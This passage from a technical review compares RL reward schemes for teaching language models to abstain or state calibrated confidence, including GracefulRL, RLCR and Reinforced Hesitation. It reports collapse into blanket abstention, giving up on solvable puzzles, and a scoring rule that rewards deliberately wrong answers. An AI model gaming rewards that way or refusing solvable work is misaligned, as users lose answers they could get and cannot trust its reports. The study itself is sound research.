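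Such exceptions just below 1 occur because p can rise during training. At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-level puzzles, all four runs fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then climbed back to 68–85%. Meanwhile, the share of valid attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which took the ratio above 1. The race in the title is whether attempts become good enough to be worth making before the policy stops making them.

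To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery, which gave reward r with probability p whether or not the attempt was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but better attempts received no extra reward. In nine matched pairs of runs with ratios below 1, all the lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs stayed honest, two collapsed and two ended in between. The comparison covers Datalog, and they didn't run a lottery for abstention.

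A ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee steady progress. Half of the programs are correct, and as the model learns to call those programs "correct", it also says so more often about buggy ones. At a ratio of 1.25, both code models' honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Rewarding bug-finding too heavily causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, compared with 79% and 78% at a ratio of 2. Neither complication arises with abstention on solvable problems, because "I don't know" isn't the right answer to any of them.

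Because of the race, it may help to start with a generous ratio and lower it once p has risen. On three-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest throughout three runs, whereas a model that started untrained fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. The equivalent for abstention, which the researchers didn't try, would be to start with a small penalty and raise it later. KARL's first stage serves a similar purpose.

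### Keeping rare successes from losing their influence

Another repair changes what the optimiser maximises. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, start from a reward of 1 for success, c for an abstention or other safe fallback, and 0 for an error, which puts the answer threshold at c. Let p_S be the probability that a rollout succeeds, p_F the probability that it falls back and p_E the probability that it fails. The usual objective is p_S + c × p_F, and its gradient vanishes as any one outcome becomes certain. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

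(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E).

Differentiating log p_S divides the gradient of p_S by p_S, so a success has more influence when successes are rare. Only success matters when c = 0, and only avoiding errors matters when c = 1.

In a group of N rollouts with N_S successes and N_F fallbacks, the program gives each success a weight of (1 − c)/(N_S + ε) + c/(N_S + N_F + ε), each fallback only the second term, and each error 0. It then subtracts the group mean. The small number ε limits the weight of very rare events. With 32 rollouts, c = 0.4 and ε = 1, a lone success among 30 fallbacks and one error has a weight of 0.31. With 16 successes, 15 fallbacks and one error, each success has a weight of 0.05.

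The logarithms also change which policy is best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the objective is highest when the policy attempts the question in a share

(1 − c)/(1 − p)

of its rollouts, or in all of them if p is at least c. Above the threshold this agrees with the ternary reward, but below it the policy should still answer sometimes. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.3, it should answer 29% of the time, whereas the ternary reward would have it always abstain. The objective gives up some caution in exchange for continued practice. If successes are so rare that no group contains one, only the second term has any effect, and the policy can abstain more than the formula implies.

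Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics with five values of c, each paired with an instruction that ranged from "Be very optimistic" to "Be quite careful". On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the model made errors on 79.1% of attempts with the most optimistic instruction and 8.9% with the most careful one, while its success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower with the careful instruction. The same trained model produced both results, so one model can learn several levels of caution, though Mohamadi and colleagues' model hardly did.

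The careful setting, c = 0.8, corresponds to an error penalty of 4. An error rate of 79.1% leaves at most 20.9% for successes, so the careful setting succeeded on at most 17.8% of problems. Its successes outnumbered its errors by no more than two to one, so at a penalty of 4, always abstaining would have scored higher on AIME. The careful setting beats constant abstention only if the penalty for an error is less than about twice the reward for a correct answer. It is still a large improvement for a user who wants some answers and would otherwise have to check four wrong ones for each right one.

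With c = 0.4, ordinary training using RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, led Qwen3-1.7B to abstain on every problem. With the same c, GracefulRL reached 21% success and 58% abstention on the training problems. In the game Minesweeper, where falling back means ending the game without hitting a mine, GracefulRL with c = 0.5 succeeded in 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. Training that rewarded only success succeeded in 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%.

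GracefulRL can also collapse. In a maze task with c = 0.8, the policy stopped attempting to reach the goal when trained with 16 or 32 rollouts per update, but still sometimes reached it with 64. A success can have extra influence on an update only if it appears among that update's rollouts.

### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The policy answers every question and reports its confidence. Once the model is in use, a program withholds low-confidence answers. Because every rollout contains an answer, the policy always produces the evidence it needs to learn.

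Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train such reports with a method they call RLCR. If the policy states a confidence q, its reward is

1 − (q − 1)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

The squared terms are the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that it pays most on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. To see why, suppose the answer is right with probability p. The expected penalty is

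p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Changing q affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p. At p = 0.3, a policy that states 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while one that states 0.9 earns −0.27.

With truthful confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the policy also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property when combined with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score penalises uncertainty so heavily that a policy with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

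Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under a right-or-wrong reward, and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21. A gap of 0.21 matters when a program applies a fixed confidence cut-off, because answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 may be right only 60% of the time.

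Because the expected reward grows as p², raising p from 1% to 2% increases it by only 0.0003, so the policy gains little reward by improving on hard questions. Che and colleagues therefore give correctness more weight than the Brier score. With twice the weight, the same improvement adds about 0.01 to the expected reward. In their experiments, training on correctness and confidence together raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43% to 69%. But they read the confidence from the model's activations with a linear classifier, so they didn't test whether the model can state it in words.

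### Confidence reports against trained abstention

Two experiments compare these approaches directly. Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR model on MATH and withheld its answers when its stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). They compared it with the Reinforced Hesitation model for the same λ.

| Penalty λ | RLCR, correct / wrong | Reinforced Hesitation, correct / wrong | Advantage of Reinforced Hesitation, in points of reward |
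|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% / 11.3% | 88.5% / 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3% / 7.4% | 87.6% / 6.3% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 85.8% / 6.1% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 81.8% / 5.2% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7% / 2.6% | 62.9% / 2.8% | +18.6 |

Training for abstention did better at every penalty above zero, but the largest gap partly reflects the choice of cut-off. The RLCR results for λ = 2 and λ = 5 are almost identical, so the model rarely stated a confidence between 0.67 and 0.83. Raising the cut-off from 0.83 to 0.91 removed nearly half of its correct answers. Keeping the 0.83 cut-off at λ = 10 would have raised RLCR's score from 16.7 to 22.9, closing a third of the gap. Reinforced Hesitation required five trained models, while RLCR used one.

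Arora and colleagues made a fairer comparison in this respect by trying a range of cut-offs. GracefulRL still had a higher success rate at the same error rate for both model sizes. However, RLCR's accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then fell while its Brier score kept improving, and the smaller RLCR model stated only confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Both problems concern how well RLCR trained, and Arora and colleagues suggest that a logarithmic objective like their own might preserve more of its accuracy. Neither experiment gave correctness the extra weight that Che and colleagues recommend, so the results favour trained abstention over RLCR as published but don't settle which approach is better.

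### What these rewards leave unexplained

A low success probability can have any of the causes that make a whole group fail, and these rewards treat those causes alike. Many of the resulting abstentions seem to happen because the policy gave up its search. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions on the Knights and Knaves puzzles and found that 59% cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". When they asked the λ = 1 model again after each abstention, up to 64 times in all, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four in five of the recovered answers were right, so the model could often solve a puzzle after first answering "I don't know".

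One of Arora and colleagues' examples is a problem about drawing marbles from an urn. The model made an algebraic mistake, reached an equation with no whole-number solution, detected the conflict with the problem and abstained. That was better than guessing, but the model had the facts and method it needed, and the problem was sound.

A confidence report has the same limitation. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of their HotpotQA questions, so a confidence of 0.2 might mean that the prompt lacks the evidence, that the model has misread it or that the reasoning is too hard. They note that their analysis doesn't separate uncertainty about the world from the model's own limits. GracefulRL's behaviour also carried over from difficult problems to defective ones. After training only on mathematics, the model abstained more accurately on AbstentionBench's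 unanswerable questions when told to be careful (an average score of 0.68 out of 1) than when given a more optimistic instruction (0.47). This transfer is useful, but the model gives the same "I don't know" whether a problem is too difficult or defective.

All of these rewards also depend on the answer key. If the key is wrong, a ternary reward can teach a policy to abstain. Under RLCR, a policy that answers correctly then gets the most reward by stating a confidence of zero, and the program will withhold its correct answer from the user.
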